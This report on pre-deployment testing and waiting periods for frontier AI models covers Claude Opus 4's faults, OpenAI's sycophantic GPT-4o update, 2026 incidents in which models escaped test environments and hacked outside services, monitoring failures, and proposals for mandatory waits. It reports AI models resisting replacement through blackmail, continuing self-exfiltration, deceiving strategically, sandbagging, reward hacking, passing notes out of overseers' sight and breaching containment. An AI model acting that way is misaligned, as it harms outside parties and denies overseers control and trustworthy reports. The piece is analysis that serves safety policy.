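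Staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it, but Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause, and it had to change its fine-tuning in several other ways. The released model very rarely obeyed such prompts, and its rate on the medical test fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

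Early testing clearly helped, because it found the fault during fine-tuning, when Anthropic could still correct it in the training that remained. If testers had seen only the release candidate, Anthropic would have had to redo some of the fine-tuning and repeat the tests, or release the model with the fault. Some testers also passed their findings to the fine-tuning team as they worked, which resembles the dialogue that Clark and colleagues saw in Japanese car projects.

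Two other faults turned out less well.

| Fault | What Anthropic did | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed harmful system prompts | Restored the missing data and made several other changes during fine-tuning | Very rarely did so |
| Imitated a deceptive AI from a published experiment | Added training examples of normal responses | Largely stopped |
| Carried on with an escape it believed it had already begun | Added corrections very late in training | Largely unchanged |

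The imitation began in pretraining. About 150,000 transcripts from an Anthropic experiment, in which a fictional AI deceives its developer, had ended up in the pretraining data. Repeating the pretraining would have been very expensive, so staff corrected the behaviour during fine-tuning instead. Anthropic can also no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment for this model.

The third fault was that the model usually continued when tests led it to believe it had already started copying itself out of Anthropic's control. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic says the fault is still largely present because the company added corrections so late. Anthropic did not consider it an immediate threat, because models rarely started an escape and the company's security was strong enough to stop one.

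Finding a fault before release doesn't commit a company to fixing it. Anthropic also reported that the model often attempted blackmail in a contrived test where its only alternative was to accept being replaced. In one version of the test, it did so in 84 percent of runs. The company released the model anyway, judging that the model generally preferred safe behaviour and was bad at pursuing harmful aims on its own.

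### A failed test that nobody repeated

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of the model. Apollo found that the snapshot strategically deceived people more than any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Fortune (2025) and others reported the warning when the model came out.

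Anthropic said these findings largely matched its own and mostly reflected the snapshot's obedience to harmful system prompts, which the company had not yet corrected. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, but based on its own tests of similar situations, it believed the finished model behaved roughly like others already in use.

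That may well be true, but engineers who strengthen a door hinge after it breaks would normally repeat the test on the new hinge. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* calls the decision not to hire Apollo again for the final evaluation "a strange choice", but thinks far worse of companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them.

Apollo's tests would have been especially useful because Anthropic had used its own tests to guide training. A company that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test may remove the underlying fault, or only the signs of it that the test can detect. A pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) has an appendix on how early alignment evaluations affected training.

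There was little sign that the finished model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Anthropic automatically searched 414 test conversations and found possible signs of recognition in 5.

### Reports of shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they had only days, sometimes less than a week. One tester called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives the same account of a cut from months to days. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race* adds that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the final one.

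When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities. That reply doesn't establish how long testers had for any particular model.

Testers can miss faults in a short test because they run out of time, and even a thorough test of an earlier version will miss any faults that further training creates. But if testers have studied several checkpoints for months and training then changes the model little, a few days may be enough to check the final version.

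How much a shorter test misses depends on how quickly faults appear. In the curve Qian fitted to mobile phone tests, five days would reveal about 36 of 52 faults, and 12 days revealed 50. Automatic tests of an AI model may follow a similar pattern, because a company with enough computers can run thousands of questions in a day. But specialists looking for a new way to misuse the model need time to learn how it behaves, and extra computers don't replace that time.

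The newspaper's reports rely largely on unnamed sources. They are evidence that OpenAI was taking a greater risk, but they don't connect the shorter tests to a specific fault that reached the public.

### The GPT-4o update

Two weeks later, OpenAI completed its usual tests and released a faulty update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

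OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault arose when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's tendency to flatter.

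OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval offered little reassurance, because people may like a model that tells them what they want to hear. Unlike the managers in Ford and Sterman's study who kept quiet about problems, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the good scores.

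Overlap didn't cause this failure, because OpenAI finished its planned tests and reviewed the results before releasing the model, as in a sequential project. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. The company needed a test for flattery, and could have made earlier use of the research it already had under way on related problems. It has since promised to add such a test and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release.

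After four days, little new work depended on the update and the old version was still available, so OpenAI fixed the problem quickly and with little effort. But OpenAI acknowledges that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and restoring the old version couldn't change the advice they had already received from the faulty one.

A larger trial before release might have helped if users could have described what bothered them instead of only giving a rating. OpenAI says it will sometimes offer new models early to volunteers who want to give direct feedback. This would test the models in real use while exposing fewer people to any fault.

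### Tests that caused harm in 2026

If a company tests a car before its design is final, the worst result is usually a wasted prototype. But an AI model that can use a computer may do damage outside the test, as happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach of Hugging Face to an unreleased model. Anthropic said the same month its Claude models had hacked three companies during its tests.

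Both companies ran their tests without some of their usual protections. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test. Anthropic's models ran without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. There can be a good reason to do this, since testers who want to know the most a model could do have to remove safeguards that would stop it from trying. But the test environment then has to contain the model without those safeguards.

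In this report's terms, the companies were both testing early and committing early. The tests were useful because they could reveal dangerous abilities before release. But the companies ran them in environments that they had not yet shown could contain models this capable. A failure of the environment immediately affected other people's systems, even though the public had never used the model.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* recounts that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and halted its cybersecurity evaluations. The next day, it connected the activity to the attack. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had already been passing notes to one another for months, and that the company's monitoring failed to flag their activity during the attack.

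The fault lay partly in the models and partly in the test environment and the monitoring. In its analysis, OpenAI listed reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes, and these tendencies may already have been present in earlier versions. The company had months of what Cooper calls undiscovered rework. By the time it discovered the problem, it was also developing another model, Astra, and running a large programme of training and evaluation with similar equipment.

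### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced work twice in less than three months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices the suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and discloses it |
| 7 August | OpenAI concludes that Astra may have critical cybersecurity abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
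| 20 September | An agent in a training run reaches the internet, and OpenAI stops the run and later pauses other work |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes the paused work |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Immediately after the July incident, the company had also stopped its leading models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart. On 18 August, the largest planned training run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold, but work on customer products continued.

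During this time, staff separated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from one another. Monitoring had concentrated on models that staff were using and on the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but OpenAI now required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at or above the level of its Sol model could use tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. If it flags a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

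In the September incident, an agent that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and used a public chatbot service. The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Detection was much quicker than before the July attack, but the company still couldn't reliably stop a run.

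OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its report, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), says the company's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause lasted 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed in offline environments.

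These pauses resemble rework in the models of overlap. Containment is the upstream stage, because training and testing depend on it. OpenAI began this downstream work before it knew the containment was good enough, then had to stop and rebuild the systems that work depended on. The second pause resembles another round of Cooper's rework cycle.

Only part of the cost counts as rework. OpenAI would have had to pay for stronger isolation and monitoring even if it had built them first. The extra cost of starting early comes from interrupting jobs, moving them to new systems and making repairs in a hurry. OpenAI says the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, a phrase that covers both kinds of cost.

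The two pauses add up to about 25 of the 74 days between 19 July and 1 October. This is only a rough measure of the delay, because work did not stop across the whole company and the largest run waited longer than two weeks. We also don't know how long it would have taken to build better containment first.

Suppose building the better containment first would have taken six weeks. If each day of pause delayed the project by a day, starting without it and pausing for 25 days would still have saved 17 days. The overlap would have counted as a success under the inequality d_e + d_x < d_t, which includes only the developer's time, even though five outside services would still have been hacked.

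### Months of use before release

Many safety reports come out when a company releases a model to the public, but its staff may already have been using the model for some time. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* says that companies often use their most capable models internally for months before release. It objects that nearly all the AI bills in the US Congress focus on tests before public release.

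METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this earlier period in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people knowing about it. This finding doesn't mean that they started one. But a test before public release would come too late to prevent one, because the agents were already at work inside the companies.

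The ability gap between internal and public models may have been fairly small at the time. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of the report, METR found that none of the internal models was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May 2026. Because the comparison is with models documented by May, an internal model could still have been well ahead in February if its developer then published details of it or a rival caught up. A company can also document a model without making it generally available.

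A company's newest release is not always its best model. In its May 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) said the new model was no advance on its most capable one, Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who read only the tests of each new release could therefore have a poor idea of the most powerful system in use at the company.

The longer staff use a model, the more they build with it. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development by September 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If the model turns out to have a serious fault, checking everything it has produced is a far bigger job at 26 percent than at 1 percent. Internal deployment has therefore become a riskier form of early commitment.

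Internal use can also reveal a fault before the public is exposed to it, as when OpenAI paused its staff's access to a faulty model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for pausing access and for publishing a candid account. Overlap helped here because few people had access and the company acted on what they found. If thousands of staff had been using the model for important work, the same fault would have caused more harm.

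### Would testers inside the company have helped?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because such incidents arose much earlier in development. Apollo says that until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its public release.

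Apollo gives three reasons why such tests aren't enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, for instance if the model corrupts the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Someone who has only a copy of the model can't test those procedures. Third, models may recognise a test and behave differently.

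The point about timing is hard to dispute, because a test shortly before release can't prevent something that happened months earlier. The September incident also supports the point about procedures, since even a perfect examination of the finished model would not have revealed that an automatic shutdown in the training system didn't work.

Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators within the company, with the same access as employees. This might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI's own employees already had that access and didn't notice for months what the agents were doing. Outsiders might have looked in different places and felt freer to insist on a halt, but they would have depended on much of the same monitoring. Apollo also has an interest in its proposal being adopted, since it is one of the organisations that would do this work.

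Evaluators inside the company would still need to test the final checkpoint. In OpenAI's o3 model, deliberately poor performance became more common between a late checkpoint and release, so an evaluator who left after testing the late checkpoint would have missed the increase.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in November, announces that OpenAI has agreed to have six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months, in a pilot that will not end before 2027. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can detect such behaviour, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should make it easier to judge how much confidence to place in a finding of no problems.

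### What the published record leaves out

Companies decide most of what outsiders learn about these cases. OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that one of its agents had taken over a German wiki forum, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The company said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears during training, evaluation or use. Even METR's public report includes only material the companies approved.

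Companies that look harder for faults will tend to report more of them. Anthropic's long list of faults for Claude Opus 4 could make it seem more dangerous than a model whose developer tested a single version and published two pages. Comparing models by the number of reported faults would then favor the company that tested less.

Incidents that affect people outside the company are more likely to become public. Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole episode private. If a model had written a subtle error into its developer's training code, there would have been no outside victim to report it. The published cases therefore can't show how often faults arise during development, or what share of them early testing catches.

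Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, suspects that published evaluations may not have reflected how companies were using their models. He told reporters that companies had not necessarily done much safety testing on their internal models, and that this was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't name any. Gioino reports that Chan also called the AI tools investigators had used to search the agents' records "super, super unreliable". So investigators may have missed some faults even in the incidents they studied most closely.

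## Waiting periods and reviews between testing an AI model and using it

In late 2026, AI companies and outside writers proposed several gates that apply before public release, while staff are still training a model or starting to use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that a model can still be dangerous when the public can't use it, because staff could misuse it, it could behave harmfully on its own, or thieves could steal its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

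### Reviews without a clock

On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for continuing to train its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence. Engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power.

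A safety case for a training run might rest on two claims: that the model can't reach the internet to harm outsiders, and that staff could stop it quickly if it did. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. OpenAI made this kind of argument for the run it stopped in September, and the argument proved wrong. Writing the argument down lets testers see which assumptions to attack first.

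OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft will be hard, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. In research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model. For staff use, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, far faster than in September.

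These reviews could take a day or three months, depending on the evidence. Their weakness is that OpenAI decides when the evidence is good enough, and it loses time until it is satisfied.

### Minimum waits

A fixed wait removes some of that pressure, because nobody gains by finishing the tests early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes one as part of a US law. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model builds its successor without human understanding. Anthropic has meanwhile committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

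Both waiting periods cover only research that makes models more capable. Staff could still use the new model for other work, including safety research. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with bad aims could distort safety research.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a stricter rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights). For a set number of days afterward, the company could use that checkpoint internally only to test its safety. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait.

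The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a large advance into many small steps.

| Gate | What it blocks | When the model may pass | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety documentation | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | When the documentation is ready | OpenAI |
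| OpenAI's reviews between stages | Staff use, then public release | When the model passes the review | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's trial | Use in capabilities research | 14 days after training | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use in capabilities research | 60 to 90 days after training, at first | A qualified agency could extend the wait |
| annawang's proposal | All internal use except safety testing | 10 to 90 days after the auditor receives the hash | The auditor, for one named checkpoint in an emergency |

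The emergency exception is narrow. If a harmful model were already causing damage, for example, the auditor could let the developer use a patched model to counter it. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision.

### What a 14-day wait costs

The following calculation is an illustration and comes from none of these proposals. Suppose a company wants to use a new model for research, and its safety tests take 14 days. If it waits for the results, it always loses 14 days. If it starts at once and the tests find nothing serious, it loses no time. But with probability p the tests find a serious fault, and the company has to discard the 14 days of work and spend another u days undoing the effects. Starting at once therefore costs, on average,

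p(14 + u)

and the two choices cost the same when

p = 14/(14 + u)

If undoing the effects takes 28 days, the company should wait only if more than one new model in three has a fault this serious. If it takes 126 days, the break-even rate falls to 10 percent. On schedule alone, overlapping is better unless serious faults are common or their effects take a long time to undo.

That comparison is too harsh on waiting, though, because it assumes that research stops for 14 days. In practice, staff would carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research g times as fast, 14 days with the old one achieve as much as 14/g days with the new one, so the wait costs only

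14(1 − 1/g)

days. For a model that doubles the speed of research, this is 7 days, and with u = 28 the break-even halves to one in six. For a model that speeds up research by 10 percent, the wait costs about 1.3 days and is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is above 3 percent. So a wait is cheap for a small improvement and expensive for a big one, which is also the model most likely to have dangerous new abilities.

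The calculation also overstates the benefit of waiting, because it assumes that the tests find every serious fault. If they find only half, a company may wait and still build on a faulty model. The wait then prevents only half of the damage, and every break-even figure doubles.

### Harm that no repair can undo

The u days cover the company's own repairs but not harm to outsiders. Some of that harm can't be reversed, just as a vaccine injection can't.

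Suppose the chance of a serious fault is 1 percent, and a wait delays release by the full 14 days. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the fault would do at least as much damage as 1,400 days of delay, or almost four years. An error in a research tool would do far less damage than that, but a hidden weakness that a model introduces into all its successors could do that much. Most of that harm would fall on other people, so a company that considers only its own losses will wait too little. This is a good argument for making the wait compulsory.

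A longer wait also gives slow faults time to appear. In annawang's view, more capable models may have problems that are hard to find quickly, such as those that arise when many copies work together, when a task takes a long time, or when a model remembers earlier work. The diesel-engine test similarly showed nothing significant in its first 28 days. If an agent starts to misbehave only after 20 days on a task, a 14-day wait would delay the model's use without revealing the problem. Testing a hundred copies at once wouldn't help much, because each would still need 20 days.

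A model can still be stolen while it is kept out of use, so METR's point about theft applies throughout the wait. A long wait therefore requires good security as well as good tests.

### How much time a delay buys

Some supporters also want waiting periods to slow the whole field so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities are reached could greatly reduce the risk. The waiting periods now under discussion would probably delay those capabilities by much less.

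*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has built a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

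| Wait before use in AI research | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

Both results come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. That scope is generous, because Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

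Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The formula for the delay caused by a wait shows the same effect. Extending the wait from 14 days to 60 makes each new model arrive about 5 days later if it speeds up research by 10 percent, and 30 days later if it doubles the speed. This delay recurs with every new model, so the total can exceed 60 days. The delay per model also grows as AI does more of the research, which may be why Lifland finds a longer delay for the second milestone than for the first.

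Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Lifland reports that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from modelling a late start to pretraining while the company's other research and development continues. Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the one they would have trained in November. That improvement makes up for most of the lost time, which helps explain the gap between six weeks and three days.

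The estimate also measures only how much the delay slows progress, whereas Anthropic said it wanted to improve security and alignment before the run. The company is finishing upstream work before starting the work that depends on it, rather than overlapping the two. The extra six weeks will be worthwhile if they prevent an escape like the one at OpenAI, even if they hardly slow the field.

A government that mainly wants to slow AI down could also limit the share of computing power that a company may use for capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider this limit about as good as a wait or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the limit works immediately and the wait has longer-term benefits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* briefly discusses a much longer wait, under which only models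 at least nine months old could assist AI research.

### Rivals that don't wait

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal in which OpenAI argues that a company that waits alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI leaves open where the threshold should lie and how a company would pass.

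An American law could bind every American developer but not Chinese ones. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown, lasting many years, and thinks it would probably need an international agreement because the American lead is far shorter.

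For the waits in the table, the size of the delay limits the force of this objection. If a 60-day wait holds American companies back by four months, it can't eliminate a lead of more than four months. It would also give safety researchers only four more months.

### Keeping the best models inside

Waiting periods and reviews can also backfire if they apply only to public release. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company can keep building with a model that few outsiders have examined.

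The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would deal with this by starting the waiting period at public release. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) suggests that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel expects companies to keep their best models private for longer as AI advances, because release takes a lot of work that doesn't help their own research and because each new model may provoke a stronger political reaction. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. By Brinton's calculation, Anthropic's internal models were on average ahead of its public ones from late February to late September 2026.

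Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building the next model. The argument is convincing if the danger comes from the model's own aims, since a model that deceives its users could also sabotage its successor. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a model that would help a determined stranger make a biological weapon may be fairly safe with a small group of researchers who don't want to make one. Patel replies that if a company's monitoring can't catch a user trying to make a weapon, it can't be trusted to catch misbehaving agents in a data centre either.

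Public use would reveal some faults sooner, as it did with the flattering GPT-4o update. But users found that fault by receiving bad advice, so Patel's rule would shift some of the risk from the company's future models to its present customers. Patel would let developers finish their safety work and add safeguards before release, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

### Waiting without testing well

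Developers may also respond to a wait by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. In annawang's view, this would be a problem if they couldn't train the next checkpoint until the current one had completed its wait, because every checkpoint they registered would then delay training. This is one reason the proposal blocks only internal use.

Relying on exact hashes gives the developer a reason to leave minor faults alone. If testers find a fault on day 9 and the developer trains it away, the corrected model has new weights and a new hash, so its wait starts again from zero. Restarting the wait does ensure that testers examine the version that staff will use, which didn't happen with Apollo's deception tests on Claude Opus 4. One option that annawang mentions is to start the clock from any sufficiently similar checkpoint. That would reduce the delay caused by corrections, but someone would have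 to decide how similar the checkpoint must be, and early results can be a poor guide to the finished model.

A more basic objection is that setting a number of days doesn't determine what testers do with them. A company could run a weak set of automatic tests on the first morning and leave the model idle for the other 13 days. Like the British engine maker's gate reviews, the wait would then end on the planned date but with too few results.

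Existing guidance suggests that 14 days is also rather short. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. That is four weeks, twice as long as Anthropic's trial. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks evaluating it.

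A minimum wait still has some value, because it protects testers from managers in a hurry. OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days for some models in 2025, and a minimum wait would have given them longer. The wait works best when combined with a requirement to pass specific tests, so that a model can be used only after the wait is over and it has passed. Amodei's proposed law would partly do this, since it would also require risk assessments and outside testing.

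Lifland supports both requirements but doubts that a government should rely mainly on judging whether each model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is still so weak that such judgements will be hard to settle. A set date is a crude rule, but a company can't dispute whether the date has passed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control, for instance by keeping out new competitors. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation.

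This worry is reasonable for parts of the plan. Risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators could cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and Anthropic already does some of what the law would require of its rivals. The wait is harder to explain this way, because if "significantly greater capabilities" means greater than those of existing models, it would slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and let others catch up.

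Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. A company seeking protection from competition or lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. Details such as the definition of a covered model and the choice of auditor could still favour the companies that help write them, so it matters that someone independent of the industry decides both.
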